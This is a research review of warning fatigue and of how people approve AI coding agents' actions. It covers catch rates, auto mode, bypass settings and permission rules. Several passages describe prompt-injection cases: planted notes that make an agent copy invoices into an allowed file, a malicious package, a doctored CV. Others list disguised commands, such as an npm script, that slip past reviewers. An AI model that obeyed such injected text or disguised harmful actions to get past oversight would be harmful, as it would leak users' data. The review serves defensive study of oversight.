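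Extra clicks were a poor deterrent. Chrome required two clicks to bypass a malware or phishing warning and Firefox required one, yet Chrome users bypassed the warnings more often. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see a warning, and that further clicks rarely change their decision. They did not design the study to test this, and they say that a much more laborious procedure might deter users.

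Some of the data fit warning fatigue. Users clicked through Chrome's most common certificate error 81.8% of the time and an expired certificate 57.4% of the time. They also dismissed the common error faster, with about half of those click-throughs coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. The difference between errors also suggests that some users were reading the warnings, since Chrome put the type of error in the main text. In Firefox, which showed the type of error only in a later dialog, the type made little difference.

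Technically skilled users were not consistently more careful. Akhawe and Felt treated using Linux or a test version of a browser as a sign of skill, without checking that assumption. Linux users clicked through Firefox's phishing warning 34.8% of the time, against 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no special protection against phishing. People running Chrome's nightly test version clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, against 23.2% for the standard version. The pattern did not hold for every warning. For example, Linux users were more cautious than Windows users about Chrome's malware warning.

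Laboratory studies of similar Firefox certificate warnings had found click-through rates between 55% and 80%. In one, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The wording had changed since those studies, so the setting may not explain the whole difference between the laboratory and field results. The field data also cannot show which certificate warnings were false alarms. A user who recognises a misconfigured office server and continues has made a good decision, but it still counts as a click-through. Chrome's 70.2% click-through rate could also change with the warning's design. After Google redesigned the warning, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

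### Android permissions and User Account Control

A browser's malware warning covers the page and labels that particular site as dangerous. Early Android phones showed a permission screen for every app, malicious or not, listing what the app would be able to do, such as read contacts or send text messages. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory.

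Only 17% of the laboratory participants looked at the permissions while installing an app, and 42% did not know that permissions existed, according to a presentation by co-author Egelman (2012). In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they looked. Felt and colleagues found that only 3% of survey respondents could correctly answer all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Most people therefore could not have used the screen to make a sound decision even if they had read it.

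User Account Control (UAC) is a Windows dialog that Microsoft does not count as a security boundary. Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* describes it as an attempt to let more people work from standard accounts, which lack administrator rights. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) studied 45 users of Windows Vista and Windows 7, all of whom used an administrator account. Of these users, 91% were unaware of the benefits of a low-privilege account or the risks of a high-privilege one, and 69% did not apply the UAC approach correctly.

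That last figure covers more than clicking "yes" without reading, so it cannot be compared with a browser's click-through rate. It shows that people left the stronger protection, a standard account, unused because they did not know what it was for. A careless answer could do much more damage from an administrator account than from a standard one.

### Alerts that are hard to override

Hospitals have tested what happens when an interruption is hard to dismiss, which browser makers mostly have not. The software clinicians use to order drugs warns them about dangerous combinations, and they override most of these warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. The share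 of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90%. A high override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how many mistakes clinicians make. Many of the alerts may be irrelevant to the patient, a problem that *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* also raises.

In August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began two randomized trials of stronger alerts about warfarin. The drug prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding when taken with certain other medicines.

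*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested whether an alert works better when clinicians have to answer it. The trial assigned 1,963 clinicians either to an alert of this kind or to a commercial alert that required no answer. The alerts concerned warfarin and a group of common painkillers. Clinicians gave the desired response, not reordering the drug, to 25% of the alerts that required an answer and 28% of those that did not. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but it does not support the idea that a compulsory click makes people reconsider.

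The other trial, with 1,981 clinicians, concerned warfarin and an antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers used what Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls a "nearly hard stop". A hard stop blocks an order outright, while a soft stop only issues an alert. The nearly hard stop blocked the order unless the clinician took a deliberately inconvenient route around it. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could either enter one particular reason for the prescription, preventing a type of pneumonia, or leave the ordering system and telephone the pharmacist.

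Clinicians who encountered this stop gave the desired response to 57.2% of alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% (20 of 148) in the control group. The control was the hospitals' usual procedure, in which a pharmacist called the prescriber, rather than an ordinary pop-up. Comparing the two trials suggests that the inconvenient route was more effective than a compulsory click, though the trials involved different drugs and control groups.

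The hospital's ethics board ended the second trial early because four patients received treatment they needed late, two of them warfarin and two the antibiotic. Penn Medicine reports that none of them came to harm, but the researchers considered the delays clinically important. The board had at first objected to the study because it thought the stop would so obviously work that giving the control group the usual procedure would be unethical.

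The main measure of success obscured this problem because it counted any order that a clinician did not repeat within ten minutes as a desired response, even if the patient needed both drugs. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals received the combination, sometimes for good reason. A stop that prevents more orders scores better on this measure whether or not the orders were mistakes. An evaluation of an agent control has the same flaw if it counts blocked actions without checking how many were legitimate.

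A later review by researchers at Yale covered 32 articles on hard stops, which they defined as alerts that either prevent an action or require a third party to override them. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises the findings. Four studies compared hard stops with alerts that the clinician could dismiss by giving a reason. Hard stops did better in three, and the fourth found no difference. None of the four compared how often patients were harmed.

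The review also found that people work around hard stops. Of ten studies that reported on users' experience, three found poor acceptance. In one, clinicians avoided a note template because it contained hard stops, and the documentation it was meant to improve did not increase. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the alert threshold. Physicians often completed a compulsory pain assessment in the fastest way possible, even when this left contradictory records. Acceptance was higher where hospitals involved users in the design and responded quickly to complaints.

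### Developers who switch off certificate checks

Unlike the people in these studies, who met safeguards that someone else had built, software developers can remove a safeguard from the product itself. The best-documented case is again the certificate check. When an app opens an encrypted connection, it should confirm that the server's certificate comes from a trusted issuer and belongs to the right address. Without that check, anyone who controls the network can pose as the server and read what the app sends, and the user sees no warning.

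In *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android* (2012), Fahl, Harbach and colleagues analysed 13,500 popular free Android apps and found potentially unsafe certificate code in 1,074 (8%). They then examined 100 apps by hand and successfully attacked 41, capturing passwords and other private data.

Some of these failures were accidents. Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, found broken certificate checks in payment software, online shopping carts and a mobile banking app, and blamed confusing programming interfaces for many of them. In the widely used library cURL, one setting had to be 2 for the program to compare the certificate with the server's name. Developers who wrote "true", apparently meaning to turn the check on, got the value 1, which turned it off without an error message.

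Other developers disabled the check on purpose and meant to restore it. Fahl and colleagues interviewed developers of vulnerable apps for *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (2013) and repeatedly heard how this happened. A developer's test server often has a self-signed certificate, which no trusted issuer has vouched for, so the app correctly refuses to connect. The developer pastes in a few lines of code from the internet that make the app accept every certificate, then forgets to remove them when the app moves to a real server with a valid certificate.

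After a developer disables certificate checking to get past a problem, nothing is likely to remind anyone to turn it back on. An app that accepts every certificate also accepts valid ones, so it passes its tests and works normally for customers. The original problem stopped the developer's work at once, but the missing check becomes visible only during an attack. An agent's bypass flag can persist in the same way when someone copies a launch script from a disposable container to a laptop full of credentials.

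Google responded by letting developers, since Android 7, declare exceptions in a configuration file instead of writing their own checking code. The file has a section that takes effect only in debug builds. App stores do not accept debug builds, so an exception in that section should stop applying when the app ships. Google also tightened the defaults so that newer apps do not trust certificate issuers that a user has added to the phone and, from Android 9, refuse unencrypted connections unless the developer allows them.

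In *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2021) found custom configuration files in 99,212 of 1,335,322 apps, about 7%. Of the apps with custom settings, 88.87% weakened security below the default. The researchers also examined the code of 15,000 apps and found unsafe certificate checks in 5,511 recently published ones. When they tried to publish vulnerable apps of their own, Google Play's screening did not reliably block the apps.

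Safe defaults protected the many developers who never changed the settings. Developers who did change them usually wanted something the defaults prevented, so it is unsurprising that many in that group weakened security. The old code also kept working alongside the new configuration system, and the safe defaults did not cover it. Anderson's "always invoked" requirement addresses this weakness.

### How agent prompts differ

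The earlier studies show that repetition, rarity and false alarms can all erode attention, but their percentages do not transfer to coding agents, most obviously because the frequency of warnings differs. In Akhawe and Felt's study, Chrome installations that showed any certificate warnings averaged fewer than four in about a month. Users in Vance and colleagues' permission experiment saw about five warnings a day. The agent users Zhong and colleagues describe faced hundreds in a single session. No field study of browser or phone warnings described here approaches that rate, so it is unclear whether attention would level off or keep falling.

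Coding agents also have unusually expert users, at least for now. A developer is more likely than a typical browser user to know what `git push` does. This expertise probably helps people who read the prompt, but it may not make them read it. The browser data hint that skilled users may dismiss some warnings more readily, and clinicians override most drug alerts despite years of training. The search experiments also give no reason to think that expertise keeps people from missing rare problems.

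An AI agent's permission prompts take more work to evaluate than malware warnings. A malware warning states the danger in a sentence, and the user can obey it without understanding how malware operates. A permission prompt usually doesn't identify a danger. It displays a command, sometimes a long script, and the user has to work out what the command will do and whether the task requires it. The Android permission list is more like these prompts than any browser warning is, because it also described what an app could do and left the user to judge whether that was acceptable.

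Denying an agent's command is also often more disruptive than leaving a suspicious web page, because it interrupts work that the user asked for. Most of those commands are legitimate, so the right approval rate is high, whereas the ideal click-through rate for a malware warning is close to zero. An approval rate of 95% could come from a careful reviewer or from someone who approves commands with little scrutiny. To tell them apart, researchers have to plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how many the reviewer catches.

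## Experiments on people approving agent actions

Anthropic planted harmful requests of this kind in a study of 1,053 paid testers and published the results in its August 2026 announcement of auto mode as the default. A research vendor recruited the testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also tested its classifier on the same commands.

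The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands. That is a catch rate, the share of harmful or out-of-scope actions that a reviewer blocks, of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how many commands only the classifier or only the tester blocked, which is enough to complete the table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
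| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Adding their verdicts to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only the few commands a classifier was unsure about, but this study did not test that.

### Weaknesses of the design

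With this many testers, chance would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points up or down. The result still calls for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify changing it. The announcement also does not list the planted commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. Nor does it give a false-block rate, the share of legitimate actions that a reviewer blocks, for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment, and without that rate a high score could mean little, since a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

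The testers also had little reason to care, since they were not working on their own code and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a study environment was worth protecting. That probably lowered the catch rate. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have raised it, and readers cannot tell from the study which effect was larger.

Planting one command per person gives a good average for the group but little information about individuals. The same 13.6% could arise if one tester in seven read every prompt carefully, or if every tester read one prompt in seven. In the first case the choice of reviewers would matter more, while in the second better prompts might help.

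The software developer Simon Willison accepted on his blog the day after the announcement that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but noted that this one still missed 11% of the commands. He was most doubtful about prompt injection, where he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He imagined a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to use a second package to download model files before running the tests. The second package then steals the user's data. To a person approving it, that command would look like an ordinary setup step. Anthropic's experiment used clearly dangerous commands, so its figures do not measure how well people or the classifier would handle disguised ones.

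### Habituation or different testers

Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which makes it less likely that the later commands were harder to recognise.

The decline looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to show it to each tester. People who approve prompts quickly may get through more of them, so the group tested after 50 prompts could have included more people who were careless from the start.

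Separating these explanations requires following the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. Approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, and their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of changes written by humans fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' changes had not become smaller either.

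This is good evidence that individual reviewers change but weaker evidence that they get worse, because they may have learned from experience that the agents' work was usually sound. The analysis covered real reviews without planted defects, so it cannot show how many of the extra approvals were mistakes.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each and a coding agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, they planted a defect in the agent's code that the automatic checks did not detect. In two others the checks failed visibly, and in the remaining two the code was correct. Participants had to decide when each solution was ready to hand over.

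In the first three tasks, participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects (27.8%). After seeing how their solutions had actually performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the next three tasks. Practice may account for part of the improvement. Feedback hurt performance in searches for rare targets, but here it often revealed a defect the participant had missed, which may be why it helped.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly, though the 11 cases came from just six participants. Across the whole study, participants did no better on hidden defects after a visible failure than before one.

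In this experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 16.7%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Participants were usually confident even when they missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where this happened, they rated their confidence that the solution was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### Approving each action or writing rules in advance

The people in those studies were reviewing code or working with a coding agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, each described in plain language. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were needed for the user's requests. The other seven, such as buying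 a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, were out of scope.

Yan compared three permission systems. In the first, participants approved or denied every action. They blocked 59.6% of the out-of-scope actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

In the second, a model had already selected which actions could run without a prompt. It let eight required actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that were out of scope. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it never blocked anything, so participants still decided on every out-of-scope action, and they blocked 53.9% of them.

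Participants in the third group first wrote rules for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first, or never act. Yan estimates that this group blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). The estimated gap from the model-assisted group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

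The rules protected people poorly because most of them deferred the decision to a later prompt. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about out-of-scope actions, and participants approved 133 of them (66.8%). Only 15 out-of-scope actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The table shows the share of prompts that participants approved for each out-of-scope action. The last column includes only participants whose rule was "ask".

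| Out-of-scope action | Approve every action | Model-assisted review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
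| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

Some of the difference could come from selection, since the strictest participants may have chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. But selection cannot explain the whole gap. When all participants are counted, 60.4% of out-of-scope actions ran in the group with rules, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve each action. Yan could not determine why people who had written rules approved more. They may have taken a prompt triggered by their own rule as a sign that the system was working, and so found the action less suspicious, but this explanation is untested.

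People also approved things they had earlier rejected. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" but their rule sent the matching out-of-scope action to a prompt. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or paid less attention once the day was under way.

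No required action fell into the private-information category, so choosing "never" for it would not have blocked any. Even so, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They could not know in advance which requests would come, which makes "ask" look like the prudent choice.

The groups were not fully randomized. After the first 100 submissions, Yan recruited people only into the group with rules, to bring its size closer to the others. This did not create the result, because the gap from approving every action was already 25 points among the initial recruits, who were randomly assigned. However, the group with rules had only 16 members at that point.

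Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, and none of their ratings differed reliably between the group with rules and the other two. Yet 33 of the 35 people with rules had approved at least one out-of-scope action.

People sometimes welcome an out-of-scope action. Many would be glad if an assistant confirmed their flight, for example, and nearly all participants approved that call. Excluding it raises the catch rate for people asked to approve every action from about 60% to 68%. The money and messages were also imaginary, so a mistaken approval had no real consequences for participants.

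### What the prompt shows

A permission prompt can leave out the fact that makes an action dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send summary totals to an auditor but must not send the underlying invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, and the request does not show what the file contains.

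Eighty volunteers each saw one of four versions of the prompt, with 20 volunteers per version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
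| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps combined into one statement of the effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers who saw more information were somewhat more suspicious of all requests, but they also became better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. The share of unsafe requests they blocked rose far more than the share of legitimate ones. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of reorganizing the same facts (last row) is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate was 7.9 points with an interval that included no effect.

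Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a new interface for checking the finished work of a web-browsing agent and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but their overall accuracy was not meaningfully better. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old interface. Across the project, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

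More informative prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours. Hossain and colleagues asked for only 12 decisions, so their experiment cannot show whether the benefit would last through a session that long.

### A browser game with 409,000 decisions

In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed more than 40,000 runs of an online game, open to anyone, in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats. The average player missed a third of these threats, but the miss rate depended heavily on the type of threat.

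| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive command | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the machine | Hijacking the settings of the version-control program Git | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package with a deceptively similar name | 33.4% |
| Reading something outside the task | Displaying a file of cloud credentials | 35.0% |

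Players did worst on `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and the log just above the prompt showed that the script would send a report to an outside address. Players missed the three threats hidden behind `npm run` commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run outside code.

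Players also blocked many harmless commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which only clears a project's build output, 45% of the time. Just over a third of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% of players did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Despite its size, the game is weak evidence about everyday approval. Players chose to take part, some of them readers of the technology forum Hacker News, and one person could account for several runs. They also knew that threats were coming. Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of a run. The rise could be a sign of fatigue, but Wauters notes that players may also have been rushing as time ran out. The comparison between threat types is more useful than the overall miss rate because players faced the different types under the same conditions.

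### Agents that browse and handle office work

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an agent is acting against them. They asked 303 people to complete ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of the candidates. Participants did not know that the study was about security, and the researchers asked them afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual.

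With a single notice at the start, 8.6% of people said yes or were unsure. The share rose to 20.0% with a reminder beside every response, and to 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious. Even with the alert, three-quarters of people were unaware. These figures measure only noticing, which may not lead someone to stop an action. They are also rough, because the paper gives the group sizes as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another.

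People with relevant technical expertise noticed slightly less often than others in all three groups. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judged the quality of the agent's work and assumed the agent itself was sound. The differences were only a few percentage points, so they are weak evidence for this explanation.

Supervision can improve results even when people notice less. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment on websites with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data. Its 22 participants completed eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, doing eight others. With the agent, they avoided ten of the 16 designs more often, two less often and four equally often. Avoidance of pre-ticked boxes rose from 33.3% to 80.0%.

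Participants often avoided manipulative designs without noticing them, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. They tended to focus on whatever the agent was looking at and reported noticing fewer of these designs than when they worked alone. Some of the improvement must also be due to Operator, which the researchers chose because it was the best of six agents at avoiding these designs.

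In that study, participants almost always examined the action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. This differs sharply from Anthropic's result. Operator asked only at sensitive moments, whereas Anthropic's testers could see 50 prompts or more. The researchers did not plant errors in those confirmations, so they did not measure how many errors participants would have caught.

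### Why the catch rates differ

The experiments on approving individual actions produced catch rates from 14% to 76%.

| Experiment | Share of prompts that were harmful or out of scope | Participants' task | Catch rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | Coding, with prompts along the way | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, plainest prompt | 50% | Reviewing an agent's requests | 45.0% | 8.3% |
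| Yan, approving every action | 39% | Supervising an assistant | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Wauters | About 34% | Spotting threats against the clock | About 66% | Not reported overall |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 50% | Reviewing an agent's requests | 75.8% | 14.2% |

Prompt clarity is the best-tested explanation, since Hossain and colleagues varied it directly and the catch rate rose by about 31 points. But it cannot explain why Anthropic's figure is the lowest, because Anthropic's commands were supposed to be clearly dangerous, and players of Wauters's game caught 88% of the obviously destructive ones. The most likely explanation is that many of Anthropic's testers never read the command, so its wording could not help them. Anthropic did not report reading times or eye movements that could confirm this.

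The awareness explanation has partial support. Li and colleagues randomly assigned people to stronger or weaker warnings, and the stronger ones roughly doubled or tripled the share who noticed something wrong. But none of these experiments gave the same prompts to both people who expected threats and people who did not. The prompts also interrupted Anthropic's testers while they were coding, whereas participants in the other experiments only had to judge the agent's actions. This difference probably matters a great deal, but that too is conjecture.

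The rarity of threats fits the pattern and has strong support from visual search experiments, but its effect on approval prompts is untested at realistic levels. In the closest comparison, from Yan, the model removed eight harmless prompts, which raised the out-of-scope share from 39% to 70%. People knew that the assistant was asking because it was unsure, but they caught no more out-of-scope actions than people who saw every action. Both shares are far higher than a developer would see in ordinary work, where a whole day may pass without a dangerous command. Hossain and colleagues leave varying the share of violations to future studies.

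Anthropic's experiment comes closest to daily use in that the prompts interrupted other work and danger was rare. Its 13.6% is therefore a better estimate for a busy developer than the 60% or 66% from people who were watching for problems. It could still be too low for someone working on their own machine, with files they would hate to lose.

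## What developers do with permission settings

Developers who use Claude Code on their own projects approve nearly every request it makes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic gave the figure as 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. But some gap would exist even if everyone read every prompt. A user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach to the task, whereas a permission prompt usually concerns one routine command. The 39% figure does show that developers are willing to refuse a proposal when they can easily judge it.

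### What an approval rate can show

An approval rate on its own is a poor measure of how carefully people review, because nearly all requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who blocks exactly the harmful ones approves 99.9% of requests, only 0.1 percentage points less than someone who approves everything without looking.

More generally, let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the user denies. Then:

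approval rate = (1 − *h*) × (1 − *f*) + *h* × (1 − *c*)

When *h* is very small, the catch rate hardly affects the result. The table shows three reviewers who each see 100,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and approve 97%.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests denied | Harmless requests denied | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 100 | 2,900 (2.90%) | 0 |
| Catches 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment | about 14 | about 2,986 (2.99%) | about 86 |
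| Catches nothing | 0 | 3,000 (3.00%) | 100 |

All three deny far more harmless requests than harmful ones. A developer may have good reason to deny a harmless request, for example when the agent has misunderstood the task.

A 97% approval rate would show that users miss most harmful requests only if such requests were common. If 10% of prompts were harmful, users who denied only 3% could have caught at most three in ten. The share in ordinary work is probably far lower. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public API were irreversible, and users presumably wanted most of those, such as an email to a customer. Harmful requests may be more common among permission prompts than among all actions, since harnesses let many harmless actions run without asking.

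The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Denials fell by more than half, which would fit habituation, but Anthropic released new models in those months that may have made fewer requests worth refusing. The company does not explain how it calculated either figure.

Product design also affects the approval rate by determining which actions require approval, as well as by leaving stored answers out of the count. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, reports that OpenCode allows almost everything inside a project by default. OpenCode prompts for approval mainly when an agent tries to access files outside the project or files that often hold passwords, or when it seems stuck in a loop. A careful person could therefore have a lower approval rate in OpenCode than in Claude Code's Manual mode because OpenCode shows fewer trivial prompts.

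Response times would help to separate reading from reflex, but Anthropic gives none alongside its approval rates.

### Allow rules and bypass mode

Stored settings are more informative because they record what a user has decided not to be asked about. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as `Bash(python:*)`. An interpreter runs code written in a particular language. This rule therefore lets the agent run any Python program, including one it just wrote, which in practice is close to allowing everything.

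Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. In the second, about half did, or roughly 24% of all active users.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. In that figure, someone who once exempted `npm test` counts the same as someone who always works without prompts. The share of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, 25%, is a better measure of how often people work with prompts off, although heavy users contribute more of those sessions than occasional users.

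Anthropic does not report where the bypass sessions ran. Some presumably ran in containers, as the company advises, while others may have run on laptops that held production passwords. The laptop sessions would be far riskier, but both kinds are grouped together in the records.

### Settings in public repositories

The security company UpGuard looked for the same behaviour in 18,470 public Claude configuration files from GitHub and announced the results in *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026). BriefGlance's summary, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Coding Tools Unrestricted Access*, reports that 14.5% of the files allowed any Python code to run and 14.4% allowed any JavaScript code to run in Node.js.

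These files are a skewed sample. Developers do not usually commit their local settings to a repository, so UpGuard could collect only files that someone had published, deliberately or by accident. Its headline also refers to developers, but it counted files. Soldani notes that a project's own settings cannot switch on bypass mode, so public files cannot show how many people use it.

UpGuard gives one explanation for why rules become so broad. When Claude Code offers to remember an answer, it may suggest a rule that covers the command with any arguments, such as `curl` with any web address or `python` with any script. These suggestions cannot directly explain Anthropic's 49.5%, which counts rules users created manually, but people may copy the pattern when they write their own.

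Suggesting a permission rule broader than the approved command is a design choice. According to *Harness Engineering*, OpenCode uses a list of about 130 commands to determine how much of an approved command to keep in the rule. If a user always allows a `git commit` command, the rule covers other `git commit` commands but not `git push`.

Stored rules can also leak credentials. The AI security company Lakera monitored about 46,500 packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, and found local Claude settings files in 428 of them. Of those files, 33 contained credentials. One allow rule held a username, a password and an email address. This probably happens when a user approves a command that contains a password and the harness saves the whole command as a rule. If the file is then published in a package, anyone who downloads it can read the password.

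Many developers also write restrictions, but often only as instructions to the model. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files. An AI model picked out 870 security rules, and two security practitioners checked a sample of its classifications. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had an equivalent among Claude Code's built-in controls, depending on how exact the match had to be.

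For example, a developer who writes "Do not run rails credentials" could add a deny rule for that command. The built-in controls cannot enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because they cannot search the contents of a commit for secrets. The two rules look alike in the file, and the developer gets no indication that Claude Code could enforce only the first. Yan measured whether a suitable control existed, not whether the developer had switched it on, so the share of rules with an active control may be even lower. The search method also missed about a third of the security rules in the files.

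### How habits change with experience

Coding agents request so many commands that approving each one is laborious. *One Prompt, Ten Commands* (Trent, 2026) reports figures from BeyondTrust, which sells security controls for agents. On its customers' computers, coding agents requested about 1.28 million shell commands over four weeks in response to roughly 132,000 instructions, or nearly ten commands per instruction. At that rate, a developer who gives an agent 20 instructions a day sets off almost 200 commands. Under most products' default settings, many of these would run without a permission prompt.

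Developers approve fewer of these commands individually as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study of Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions with every action approved automatically. The share was over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

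This account is plausible, but the data do not establish it. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users taking a while to change the setting. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who stopped earlier. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would lead them to interrupt more even if they watched no more closely.

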